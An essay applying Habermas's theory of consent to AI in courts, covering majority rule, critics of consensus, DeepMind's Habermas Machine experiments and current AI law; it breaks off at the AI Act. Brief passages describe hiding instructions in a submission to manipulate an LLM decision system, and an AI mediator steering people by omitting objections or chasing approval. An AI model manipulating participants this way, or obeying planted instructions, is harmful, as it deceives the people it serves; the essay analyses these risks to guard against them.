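Suppose Amsterdam's city council had voted on Smart Check in 2022 and approved it by 25 votes to 20, with the Participation Council still objecting. If a norm is valid only when everyone possibly affected could agree to it, the 20 votes against might seem enough to make the system illegitimate.

Many readers take Habermas to require unanimous agreement on laws. Bohman argues that Habermas's democratic principle sets the standard at unanimity, which no culturally diverse society could reach on every law. Habermas encourages this reading when he writes that a consensus reached through argument, unlike a compromise, must rest on identical reasons that convince everyone in the same way. But in the same book he writes that conflicting beliefs and interests find recognition in "revisable majority decisions as well as in compromises", which would make no sense if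 every law required unanimity.

Habermas's standard is a test of reasons, though it is commonly read as a voting rule. A legislator can learn from a vote only how many people the reasons have persuaded so far.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christopher McMahon objects that if a norm's validity consisted in everyone's joint agreement, a person who broke the norm would no longer agree to it. The norm would then no longer be valid, and nobody could call the breach a mistake. An official who jailed people unlawfully could abolish the rule against it just by disagreeing. McMahon thinks this objection applies to Habermas. It does if agreement means a verdict that everyone must keep endorsing, but not if it means that the reasons for the rule withstand the official's objections.

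### Four choices about AI in court

Habermas thinks the agreement people should look for depends on what they are deciding. He distinguishes moral questions, questions about a community's identity and values, practical questions about means, and conflicts of interest that call for a bargain. A court service that adopts AI is likely to face all four.

Jailing someone before trial on a risk score alone raises a moral question, because it concerns how the state may treat anyone, citizen or not. Habermas (1998) would therefore ask whether all concerned could accept the practice as equally in their interest. Suppose that 40 of every 100 defendants with a certain score would commit another offence if released. Detaining all 100 protects the victims of those 40 but also jails 60 people who would not have committed another offence. Potential victims have a strong reason to want protection, but a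 judge could hear each defendant for half an hour and still detain the dangerous ones. Skipping the hearings would save 50 hours of court time, but a defendant who could have shown that the score was wrong about her has no reason to accept that saving as grounds for jailing her unheard.

A majority cannot make such detention right by voting for it. Lawmakers would have to write the ban into a statute or constitution and courts would have to enforce it, but both could still be mistaken about its scope. Someone might show, for example, that releasing a defendant even for the hour before a hearing would endanger a witness. That would justify holding the defendant for that hour, and lawmakers could add the exception without giving up the ban.

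Suppose a woman wants £800 back from a builder. The court can decide from the documents alone in two weeks if an AI system sorts them and drafts a decision for a judge to check. If she wants to speak to the judge in person, she has to wait nine months. If both procedures are equally accurate, neither needs to wrong anyone, and different countries could reasonably choose differently. Habermas calls such questions "ethical", in a narrower sense than the everyday one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citizens who debate them ask whether a policy fits their identity and commitments so far, and how they want to carry these forward. People who remember courts that decided cases behind closed doors may insist on a hearing, while people who have seen many builders go bankrupt may prefer a quick decision.

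The reasons therefore have to convince only the members of that community. Parliament can choose by majority after a public debate, and a later parliament can choose again. Morality still limits the options, so parliament could not adopt a paper procedure that shut out people who cannot write.

Which of two transcription models makes fewer errors is a practical question. Suppose model A gets 3 words in 100 wrong for most speakers, but 15 in 100 for speakers with a strong accent. Model B gets 5 and 7 wrong. If speakers with a strong accent say one word in ten, the overall error rates per 100 words are:

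A: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2

B: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2

Engineers can settle these figures without asking the public, provided that they publish the test so that a litigant's lawyer can challenge it, and repeat it whenever the supplier updates a model. But they cannot settle which model the court should buy. Model A makes fewer errors overall but more than twice as many for people with strong accents. Choosing a model therefore means choosing between a lower average error rate and a fair hearing for every witness, and engineers have no special authority to make that choice.

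The last choice is how courts should share the cost. Suppose three courts can buy separate licences or share a cheaper one, which the supplier offers only if all three join. The table shows what each would pay, in thousands of pounds a year.

| | City court | Town court | Rural court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate licences | 600 | 300 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Shared, in equal parts | 267 | 267 | 267 | 800 |
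| Shared, by caseload | 480 | 240 | 80 | 800 |
| Shared, with equal savings | 500 | 200 | 100 | 800 |

The rural court would reject equal shares, since it would pay more than it does alone. The city and rural courts prefer to pay by caseload, while the town court prefers equal savings. Each formula has some merit, and the courts may simply strike a bargain that each can accept for its own reasons.

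In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas sets conditions for a fair bargain. Everyone must do better than they would without a deal, nobody may free-ride, and nobody may put in more than they get out. These conditions are not quite enough, because the city court could still threaten to leave unless the town court paid £290,000 and the rural court £190,000. Both would still save £10,000, but the city court would keep £280,000 of the £300,000 that sharing saves, only because it can manage best without a deal. Habermas therefore also wants the parties to have equal chances of influencing one another, and people have to settle by argument whether the bargaining rules provide this. A ministry could remove the city court's threat by appointing an arbitrator to set the shares if talks fail. The courts could renegotiate when the contract ends or their caseloads change. They could not fairly agree to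 raise litigants' fees instead, since no litigant took part in the bargaining.

### Majority rule as a pause

If parliament chooses the paper procedure for small claims, a minority will still think the choice was a bad one. Habermas describes a majority decision as a break in a continuing discussion, made because people have to act before they agree. He takes this idea from Julius Fröbel, a radical democrat during the 1848 revolution in Germany. Fröbel asked the minority only to refrain from acting on its convictions until it had persuaded enough people to win a vote. It did not have to admit that it was wrong or give up its aims.

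Bohman criticizes Habermas for treating majority rule as merely expedient. He would treat it as an ideal, provided the majority has deliberated and the minority can reasonably expect to influence and revise decisions. On his account, citizens agree to a law if they continue to cooperate in a fair and open process, even when they dislike the result. For small claims, his view is nearly the same as Habermas's. They differ more over detention, because a defendant might accept the process by which parliament makes laws and still have no good reason to accept a law that lets a court jail her without a hearing. Bohman would rely on institutions such as judicial review to correct the majority here, but judges would then need a standard other than her continued cooperation.

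Majority rule works as a pause in the debate only if the minority has a real chance of winning later. People with strong accents will always be a minority in most courts, so they cannot rely on the next vote for a better transcription model. They need either a right to an accurate transcript or allies who find their reasons convincing.

The majority also has to be able to reverse its decision. In a 1983 essay on protests against nuclear missiles in West Germany, Habermas discussed doubts about whether a majority may impose irreversible decisions. Few choices about court software are that final, but some are harder to undo than they look. If the court service moves small claims to paper, then sells its hearing rooms and dismisses its clerks, a later parliament can restore the right to a hearing, but litigants may still wait years for one. The court service could avoid this by trying the new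 procedure in a few districts first.

### When reasonable people keep disagreeing

Habermas assumes that people can tell moral questions from ethical ones, and that moral questions have answers everyone could accept. The American philosopher Thomas McCarthy doubts both. In *Legitimacy and Diversity* (1994), he argues that Habermas accommodates conflicts of interest more readily than conflicts of values, ways of life and worldviews, and so leaves disagreement "in the margins" of his idea of legitimacy.

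Suppose two people argue about whether a court may ever detain a defendant for what he might do, even after a full hearing. One thinks the state may take away people's liberty only for what they have already done. The other, whose sister was killed by a man on bail, would accept some risk of being wrongly detained herself if it made such deaths rarer. They have the same facts and argue honestly. Both ask what is equally in everyone's interest, but their different ideas of what makes a life go well are already part of how they understand that moral question, so they weigh liberty and safety differently.

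Habermas partly concedes this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his phrase "the remnant of the good at the core of the right", and he later revised his moral principle to mention people's value orientations as well as their interests. He still thinks people can often get past a conflict of values by asking the more abstract question of which rules would let people with different values live together on fair terms. For small claims, a right to a hearing on request might be such a rule. A rule for detention is harder to find, since the court has to either lock the defendant up or release him. But even these two could agree that nobody should go to jail unheard, without settling whether preventive detention is ever right, because the bereaved woman loses very little if a judge listens first.

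Habermas also replies that people who argue about justice have to assume that there is a right answer, since otherwise they would only be pushing for their own side. This plausibly explains why people argue, but it does not show that they will ever agree. Even if there is a right answer, they may not find it in the time they have.

McCarthy concludes that "the consent of the governed" must depend less on insight than Habermas claims. Citizens obey many laws they think mistaken because they regard the process as fair or want to go on living together. *Practical Discourses and the Public Sphere* accepts that social pluralism and its conflicts matter, but defends Habermas in part by arguing that his concept of the public sphere is not subject to McCarthy's criticisms. That seems right, because an open debate can bring out objections to a detention rule even if it never produces agreement.

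McMahon goes further, explaining in a UC Santa Barbara account of his work that two people can disagree reasonably even though neither thinks the other is reasoning well. Since complete consensus is virtually impossible, they need a way to decide what to do, and democracy is a reasonable one. The opponent of preventive detention may therefore think that grief has clouded the woman's judgment and still accept the result of a vote.

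On the whole, McCarthy's argument is stronger. Habermas can still say that a law is open to criticism if its defenders have no answer to a good objection. But he cannot promise the losing side that it would agree with the law if the discussion went on long enough.

### Does consensus hide exclusion?

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe is less sympathetic to Habermas than McCarthy is. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argues that every consensus is the temporary result of some people's dominance and always excludes someone. She thinks the danger is greater when people present a consensus as the outcome of reason, because those who reject it then look unreasonable. Suppose a court service consults widely and announces that the public accepts AI in court as long as a human makes the final decision. People who want no AI in court at all now look like extremists, and those who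 would trust a model over their local judge have disappeared from view. (The court service might even have used an AI system to find wording that most people would sign, which raises further problems.)

Mouffe wants democratic politics to give people real alternatives to argue over. She thinks opponents should treat each other as adversaries with a right to their views, not as enemies to destroy. She warns that where the main parties agree on everything important, people who are angry about it may turn to movements that reject democracy.

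When critics accuse the public sphere of exclusion, Habermas answers that they are relying on its own standards. A man who protests that the court service ignored his objection to all AI is claiming that he should have had a say and a reply, and he is entitled to both under Habermas's rules of argument. Mouffe could respond that this man wants a fair contest and need not believe that it will end in agreement. But she also expects political adversaries to share a loyalty to liberty and equality while they disagree about what these mean, which she calls a conflictual consensus. So she and Habermas both think democracy needs some agreement, but they differ about how far argument can extend it.

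Her warning is still useful to anyone who writes up a consultation. Appeal courts in many countries publish dissenting judges' opinions, and later courts sometimes adopt them. A report on AI in court could also print signed dissents, so readers could see which views the majority outvoted.

### Who agreed on the procedure?

Mouffe also denies that people can agree on a neutral procedure first and argue about everything else afterwards. Habermas's democratic principle leads to a related problem, because it requires law to organise the lawmaking process. That law must also be legitimate, so it must come from an earlier process organised by a still earlier law, and so on without end. The American constitutional scholar Frank Michelman pressed this objection in the 1990s. No founding assembly could meet the principle, because no legitimate law existed to govern its procedure.

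Habermas argues that the legal form and the democratic principle arise together, so neither has to come first. He calls this a "circular process" in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a 2001 essay he added that a constitution is a project that later generations continue and correct. The founders of the United States left out women and enslaved people, for example, and later citizens appealed to the constitution's own promises to argue for including them. On this account, nobody has to certify the procedure at the start, but people must be able to use it to correct its faults. This is a reasonable answer to the logical problem, though less satisfying for people who died before the correction came.

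A court service faces a smaller version of the regress when it has to decide who should settle a question. If it classifies the choice between a quick decision and a personal hearing as technical, its engineers will settle a question that belongs to parliament. But if campaigners insist that every software purchase is a moral matter, the court may never buy any software. In Habermas's theory, no official has the final say on what kind of question something is. People work that out as they argue, and anyone may challenge the classification.

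They need somewhere to bring the challenge, though. Parliament could let one of its committees take over any decision that the court service has classified as technical. The committee might misclassify questions too, but voters can replace its members. The regress then stops in practice at a body that citizens can change, even if they never all agreed to set it up.

### Would a weaker kind of agreement do?

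The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that people often manage with much less agreement than Habermas asks for. They reach what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which they accept an outcome, often with modest reasons for it, without settling their deeper disagreements. Suppose three judges rule that a court may not jail a defendant on a risk score alone. One thinks jailing someone this way violates human dignity, another thinks the scores are too inaccurate, and the third reads the statute as requiring a personal decision by a judge. They can sign the same short judgment without arguing about dignity or telling the losing side that its whole view of justice is wrong.

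This saves time and goodwill, but it makes it hard to predict when the agreement will end. If a new model predicts reoffending much better, the judge who objected to inaccuracy has no reason left to support the ruling. If parliament amends the statute, the third judge may withdraw support too. The ruling would then depend on the one judge who thought that even a perfect score should not replace a hearing. Sunstein's kind of agreement is probably enough for choosing a transcription model, which the court will replace in a few years anyway. A protection against detention has to last through changes in technology, so it is worth finding out whether people share a reason for it.

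In 2006, the political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed another target, meta-consensus, which is agreement about what is in dispute. People who disagree on a decision may still recognise each other's values as legitimate, accept each other's factual beliefs as credible, or agree on which options they are choosing between and how those options relate to one another. The two people who argued about preventive detention might never agree on a rule, but each could accept that both liberty and safety matter.

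Agreement about how the options relate can also help with a problem in majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker and others thought the idea of a common good that law could serve was an illusion. One of Riker's reasons was that majority decisions can contradict one another. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank the possible procedures for small claims as follows.

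| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Papers only | Hearing on request | Hearing for everyone |
| Group 2 | Hearing on request | Hearing for everyone | Papers only |
| Group 3 | Hearing for everyone | Papers only | Hearing on request |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer papers only to a hearing on request. Groups 1 and 2 prefer a hearing on request to a hearing for everyone. Groups 2 and 3 prefer a hearing for everyone to papers only. Whichever option parliament chooses, two thirds of the public would prefer another, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

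Suppose that after some discussion all three groups see the choice as how much of a hearing a litigant should get. Group 3 still wants a hearing for everyone, but now prefers a hearing on request to none at all. A hearing on request then beats each alternative by two groups to one, although no group has changed its first choice. Christian List and three colleagues found some evidence of this effect in a 2013 analysis of deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens answer the same questions before and after discussing an issue. Participants' rankings moved closer to a common scale, and the shift was larger on less prominent issues.

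However, Group 3 may have had a good reason for its original ranking. If hearings are available only on request, confident litigants will ask for them and frightened ones will not, so it might be fairer for everyone to rely on papers. A chair who persuaded the group to treat the options as more or less of the same thing would get a clear result by suppressing that objection. The court could instead answer it by telephoning every litigant to offer a hearing, which would give Group 3 a reason to change its ranking.

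## Can deliberation run by AI produce that agreement?

Bringing people together to argue about court procedures takes time and money, so a court service might hope that AI could do some of the work. Two proposals that invoke Habermas give AI different roles. Mingda Zhang and Qing Xu, of Yunnan University in China, would have AI systems play the people who deliberate. The AI company Google DeepMind kept human participants and built a system called the Habermas Machine to mediate between them.

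### Simulated judges, lawyers and jurors

*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) starts from a gap between how consistently LLMs perform and how willing people are to accept them in court. Zhang and Xu think consistency makes AI more acceptable in tasks with clear rules and checkable results, such as reviewing contracts, and less acceptable in tasks that call for value judgments, such as sentencing.

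Zhang and Xu's evidence for this pattern is weak because they compare figures that measure different things. For legal research, they give the share of lawyers who use LLM tools (79%); for document review, the accuracy of one model; and for advocacy in court, the share of professionals who think AI "goes too far" (96%). Only 12% of companies in one survey used AI to search electronic records for evidence, but they still count this as an accepted task because courts allow it.

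Zhang and Xu, citing Gallup, report trust of only 35% for judicial decisions. Their table describes this as trust in the "judicial system", so the figure appears to measure how many Americans trust their courts, with or without AI. If so, the low figure could just as well be a reason to try something new. Zhang and Xu also rely on Apple research for the view that AI models memorise patterns and do not reason, which AI-written mathematical proofs have since shown to be wrong. Some gap in trust between AI and human decisions probably still exists, since people in other experiments rated decisions by AI alone as less fair than human ones.

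Zhang and Xu propose a system in which software sorts incoming work into two tracks. One handles procedural tasks quickly. The other handles tasks that need value judgments, with AI agents playing judges, lawyers and jurors who deliberate with one another. People can adjust the system's values through an interface, and the design also includes a "shadow jury" and a way to correct mistakes quickly. Zhang and Xu think this would put communicative rationality into practice, but they report no trial of it.

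The sorting happens too early. The woman whom the department refused an advance would look like a routine case, with a new bank account, a high score and a rule that covers both. Software that reads only the file would put her on the fast track, where nobody deliberates, before she had a chance to mention her violent partner.

If she does reach the simulated jurors, one of them might raise a good objection that the real lawyers missed, and the court should consider it regardless of who made it. But the jurors' agreement is at most a guess about what real people could accept, because they know nothing about her life beyond what is in the file and lose nothing if the decision is wrong. If they all run on the same model, they may also share its blind spots, so a unanimous verdict from twelve of them could be closer to one opinion than to twelve independent ones.

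Simulating particular people might produce better guesses. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, discuss attempts to train LLMs as personal representatives, including one that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences. They object that such representatives start from people's existing preferences, and that people lose the chance to change their minds by engaging with those who disagree. For example, a taxpayer who favours strict fraud checks might soften his view after hearing the claimant's story. His AI representative would keep voting for strict checks, and reproducing his earlier opinion more accurately would only make it less responsive to her story.

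### Is Habermas balancing Weber's two rationalities?

Zhang and Xu explain the divergence with two concepts from Max Weber. They associate LLMs with instrumental rationality, which means choosing efficient means to an end, and justice with value rationality, which means acting on a belief that something is right in itself. They expect Habermas's communicative rationality to bring the two kinds of rationality into a "dynamic balance" through dialogue.

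Habermas's view is slightly different. Weber doubted that reason could settle a conflict between ultimate values. A judge who thinks lying unforgivable and refuses help to anyone who has ever lied is acting value-rationally in his sense, even if she cannot persuade anyone else. Habermas holds that she is claiming her principle is right, and has to defend that claim against people who reject it. Communicative rationality therefore covers both values and means, rather than simply giving each a share. *Reason and Communication*, Fuchs's essay on Habermas's legacy, describes the public sphere as a place where communicative rationality "confronts" instrumental reason.

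A court that wanted to balance efficiency against full hearings could decide 90% of its cases on a fast track and give the other 10% a full hearing. Habermas would ask whether the people on the fast track could accept the rule that put them there. If so, the court may handle their cases as efficiently as it likes. Excellent hearings for other people would not make up for a rule they could not accept.

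### How the Habermas Machine works

DeepMind's system leaves the opinions to people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, modelled it on a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing something they might all accept. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether the UK should lower its voting age to 16. A round took about 15 minutes:

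1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. An LLM drafts 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner from these predictions.
4. The system repeats this to produce several statements. The participants rank them, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. The participants privately criticise that statement. The system uses their criticisms to draft new statements, which they rank again.
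6. They choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The smaller model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each statement a score *r* for each person, and the probability that this person prefers statement *i* to statement *j* is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If statement *i* scores one point more, it rises to about 73%.

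The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs so that similar ones do not split the vote. Suppose three of five participants want a hearing for every small claim and two want decisions on papers only. The system drafts one papers-only statement and three nearly identical statements for hearings, and each of the three supporters of hearings likes a different one best. If the rule counted only first choices, the papers-only statement would win with two votes to one for each of the others. With pairwise comparison, each hearings statement beats the papers-only statement by three to two.

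### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, 75 groups each included a participant trained to write group statements, who earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. Members preferred the machine's statements to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but the researchers detected no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

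Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original in 64% to 68% of choices, depending on the set of groups. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers also had the system write new statements without the criticisms. Participants ranked these below the statements that used their criticisms.

To measure agreement within groups, Tessler and colleagues asked participants before and after the process whether they agreed with a position, then took the difference between the shares on each side. A group split four to one scores 60 percentage points, and a group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

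Other groups only read and rated each other's opinions and did not converge, which suggests that reading opinions is not enough. But participants in both conditions were unable to reply to each other, so the experiment did not compare the machine with a discussion. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from having a good common statement, whoever writes it.

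Opinion shifted towards the majority more often than away from it. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. However, the system did take dissenters into account. The researchers placed opinions and statements on a numerical scale between the two sides and estimated that minority opinions had 36% of the weight in the revised statements, although minorities made up only 29% of their groups on average.

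The researchers then recruited 200 people, representative of the UK population, for a virtual citizens' assembly that met for an hour a week over three weeks. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted an easier route for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The system cannot check facts, and the assembly had no expert witnesses, so participants changed their minds about prisons without hearing from a criminologist, a prisoner or a victim of crime, unless their group happened to include one.

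This is good evidence that the system can raise social acceptance of a statement, and sometimes of a policy. It is weaker evidence of rational acceptability, since a participant could rate a statement highly because of the reasons it gives, because of its tone, or because she wanted the group to agree.

### Is it deliberation?

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine embodies a very narrow idea of deliberative democracy. People work alone, writing opinions and rating statements, and the machine does the rest, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández concludes that this is not a deliberative process at all.

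This criticism is hard to answer. If the claimant wrote that fraud checks leave honest people without rent, and a taxpayer in her group wrote that fraud costs him money, the machine might produce a statement in favour of checks that take no more than a day, and both might sign it. But they could not question each other about how much money he thought was at stake or how long she had waited. Their criticisms would go to the machine and could affect its statement, but neither of them would be entitled to a reply.

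Some of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms go too far. He objects that an LLM generated the questions from examples the designers wrote, and that the designers then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. That would be a serious fault in a public consultation, since nobody should decide in advance what citizens may discuss. But as he acknowledges, participants could use the same tool on their own questions. He also calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian. That description fits a 2022 version, which maximised average expected agreement, better than the later one, which used a ranked vote.

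He is right that the designers misread Habermas on agreement. They say he believes that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. But in a 2022 essay Habermas called consensus "unattainable", and he asks participants to argue with the aim of agreeing and to treat any result as fallible. Palomo Hernández adds that deliberation through the machine cannot end in acknowledged disagreement. Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a group statement can set out several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of where they differ.

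Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is less dismissive. He thinks AI can help people deliberate, but he has doubts about a machine that generates consensus. His doubts concern the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and the rationality implicit in the process, and he connects them to people's practical autonomy. One reason to share the first doubt is that the participants did not work out the agreement themselves. Two neighbours who settle a dispute over a fence by talking know what each gave up and why. If they had only signed a text that a machine drafted from their separate complaints, they might be less able to revise the agreement if the fence later fell down.

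In *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, a letter to *Science*, Spang and Coeckelbergh instead call for the machine to consider how much each participant has at stake. It gives every ranking equal weight, which suits a question that affects everyone about equally. But if four taxpayers and one claimant discuss how long a fraud check may last, a statement that suits the taxpayers can win even if the claimant would lose her home under it. Giving her ranking extra weight would help, though someone would have to decide how much. She might do better with a chance to tell the other four what would happen to her.

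Private writing has advantages that these critics tend to overlook. The claimant might type something about her partner that she would never say in a room full of strangers, and nobody could interrupt her. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explores whether AI mediation could ease the "trilemma" that deliberation usually involves between wide participation, political equality and serious discussion. A court service that could hear from 10,000 people in this way would learn of more objections than from a jury of 18, but it would still have to bring at least some of those people into an argument with each other.

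Habermas disowned the project, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on 16 April 2025. According to a blog post about the article, *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he objected that the company was apparently using his name for promotion and argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it had "no intention of using the name Habermas" for any future project or service. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) states that the company acted without his approval or involvement.

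His rejection settles whether the machine had his blessing, but not whether it is any good.

### What the losing side needs to know

Suppose the court service lets such a system decide how to handle small claims. The system produces the statement "Papers by default, with a hearing where the judge considers it necessary." People who wanted a hearing for everyone ask why they lost.

Lazar and Manuali argue that democratic procedures exist in large part to give losers a clear reason to accept defeat, because people with conflicting interests cannot live together otherwise. A majority vote gives them that reason because they can count the hands. An LLM's decision does not, since nobody can inspect how the model reached it, and a second run might produce a different one. Someone with a stake in the result could also manipulate the system by hiding instructions in a submission. Lazar and Manuali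 conclude that institutions should keep LLMs well away from formal democratic decisions.

DeepMind's design partly escapes this objection, because people rank the final statements themselves and anyone can check a published voting rule. But before the vote, the system discards most of its drafts out of view, based on predictions of what people would like. A position that never reaches the ballot cannot win, however many people would have supported it. A simple improvement would be to let any participant add her own statement to the ballot.

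Lazar and Manuali also suspect that some generated statements succeed because they are vague enough to hide a disagreement. Nearly everyone could sign "AI may assist judges as long as humans stay in control," for example. A court service could check for this by asking the signatories to apply the statement to particular cases. Suppose five people have signed. All five think it allows a judge to use AI transcripts, three think it allows a judge to approve an AI draft after reading only a summary, and one thinks it allows approval in ten seconds. They agree about transcripts, but they still disagree about how much checking a judge must do, which is what they were supposed to settle.

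Conditions in the experiments were also unusually favourable. Lazar and Manuali point out that participants in projects like these, like jurors, calmly discuss matters that mostly do not concern them directly, and that almost any democratic method would look good in such conditions. They doubt the results would carry over to disputes in which people could lose money or freedom. They also think people are more willing to compromise when they meet in person, although supporters of online deliberation disagree.

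They see more promise for LLMs in the informal public sphere. An LLM could translate a proposed court procedure for a litigant who struggles with English, or help her find other people with the same complaint. Similarly, Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, regard AI summaries of public opinion as compasses that suggest directions, and warn against treating them as binding.

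Even a summary can do harm. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that LLMs tend to report what many people say and miss rare comments that matter. Suppose 10,000 people respond to a consultation on deciding small claims from written documents. Two of them explain that an abusive partner opens all their post, so they would never see a letter from the court. A summary of the most common themes would leave this out, though it is probably the best objection in the consultation. Newer models may be better at noticing such comments. A court service could test this by adding a few unusual but important objections to the responses and counting how many the summary includes.

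### When does mediation become strategic action?

A mediator who words a proposal well influences the people who read it, and AI has become very good at influencing people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Habermas does not object to persuasion itself. If an AI system changes someone's mind with accurate facts and sound arguments that she was free to challenge, it has helped her form a better-founded opinion. Whether its influence is strategic depends on the aims of the people who build and run it, since they choose what it optimises.

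DeepMind's researchers trained their system to write statements that participants would endorse. The training did not distinguish between endorsements prompted by good reasons and those prompted by soothing phrases. To that extent the system was optimised for approval, much like the human mediators with their bonuses. But it had no instructions to favour one side, and the content of its statements depended on what participants wrote. Participants also knew that an algorithm had produced the statements.

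Suppose a court service has already bought software for small claims and sets up the mediator to find wording that will win support for the software. Even if every sentence the mediator wrote were true and polite, the service would be acting strategically, because no argument from the participants could change its aim.

Participants might not notice if the AI's statements were steering them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning to one side moved further that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring about the kind of slant they measured, but a statement can also move people by leaving out an awkward objection, and still might look balanced.

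Consent that depends on deception should weaken once people learn of it, so another check is to reveal what was hidden and repeat the vote. After the first vote, the organisers could show half the participants the mediator's instructions and every objection it had left out, then let everybody vote again. Suppose 72% of each half supported the software at first. In the second vote, support is 70% among those who learned nothing new and 48% among those who saw the instructions and objections. The difference of 22 points estimates how much of the support depended on what the organisers had withheld. An independent body would have to run the check, since a court service that wanted to mislead people would be unlikely to volunteer for it.

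### Using AI to obtain consent to AI

Deliberation run by AI faces a further difficulty when the subject is AI itself. The court service might, for example, use an AI mediator to find out whether people would accept AI in small claims. People would have good reason to trust the answer only if they already had good reason to trust AI with their words, which is much of what the service was asking them.

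The people who trust AI least may also refuse to take part. Say the service invites 100 people. Thirty distrust AI and oppose using it in small claims, while 49 of the other 70 support it, so overall support is 49%. If 20 of the 30 decline to type their opinions into an AI system, the same 49 supporters make up 61% of the 80 people who remain. The service can then announce a clear majority even though nobody has changed their mind.

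The mediator may also share the faults of the system under discussion. If a model misinterprets litigants who write in broken English, a similar model is likely to misinterpret their complaints about it. The consultation would then record few such complaints, and the court service would take this as a sign that the system works well.

Companies that sell AI also have an interest in the result. Palomo Hernández suggests that publishing research on the Habermas Machine served as marketing by making AI look beneficial and reducing demand for regulation. He gives no direct evidence of this motive. But if one company supplied both the court's software and the mediator, people could object to the arrangement without proving a bad motive, just as a litigant can object to a judge who owns shares in the other side's business without proving that the judge is corrupt.

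Some circularity of this kind is harmless. Parliaments use votes to change the rules for voting, and people discuss the faults of the English language in English. This works because people who dislike the existing method can still use it to say so, and others can check that it recorded their objections correctly. An AI mediator could meet the same conditions if people could take part without it and compare what it wrote with what they had said.

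The court service could therefore randomly assign participants who would accept either an AI mediator or a human chair to groups with one or the other. Anyone who refused to use AI would join a separate group with a human chair, and the service would publish that group's conclusions alongside the others. It would also publish the original contributions, with names removed, and leave the decision to parliament. If the groups with human chairs kept raising the problem of the partner who opens the post, and the AI always left it out of its statements although participants had written about it, the service would have found a fault in its mediator. It would also have good reason to test whether the software it wanted for small claims missed similar problems.

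## Do current laws and court rules meet these conditions?

A court service that tested its AI mediator against human chairs, and published what both found, would be doing more than the law in most places requires. What Habermas's theory demands of public AI comes down to five conditions:

- Public authorisation: elected representatives have allowed the use after public debate and have settled its main choices of value.
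- Participation: the people it affects can influence whether and how the agency uses it.
- Reasons: each person learns the grounds for her own decision.
- Contestation: she can put her case to someone with the power to change the result.
- Revisability: objections can lead the agency to change the system or give it up.

No law lists these conditions in this form, but several sets of rules cover some of them. The European Union has the AI Act of 2024, which it amended in July 2026, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, published guidelines for courts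 in 2025. Some judiciaries have their own rules, including that of England and Wales, which revised its guidance in October 2025, and Canada's Federal Court, which adopted interim principles in December 2023.

| | Authorisation | Participation | Reasons | Contestation | Revisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Needs another legal basis | Optional | Yes, for high-risk systems | Complaint to a regulator | Agency updates its assessment |
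| GDPR | Statute, contract or consent | "Where appropriate" | Yes, if fully automated | Yes, if fully automated | Review when risks change |
| Council of Europe treaty | Left to states | Public discussion "as appropriate" | Enough to contest the decision | Complaint to an authority | Repeated risk assessment |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency decides | "Where appropriate" | No separate duty | Human review, where appropriate | Agency monitors and can stop |
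| UNESCO guidelines | Advice only | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| England and Wales | Judges decide | None | Ordinary judgment | Ordinary appeal | Judiciary revises guidance |
| Federal Court of Canada | Court decides | Before AI helps decide cases | Ordinary judgment | Ordinary appeal | Court revises principles |

The columns for reasons and contestation are the fullest. Even there, many of the duties have not begun or cover only some software.

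### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, which lists such systems, includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. It also covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits.

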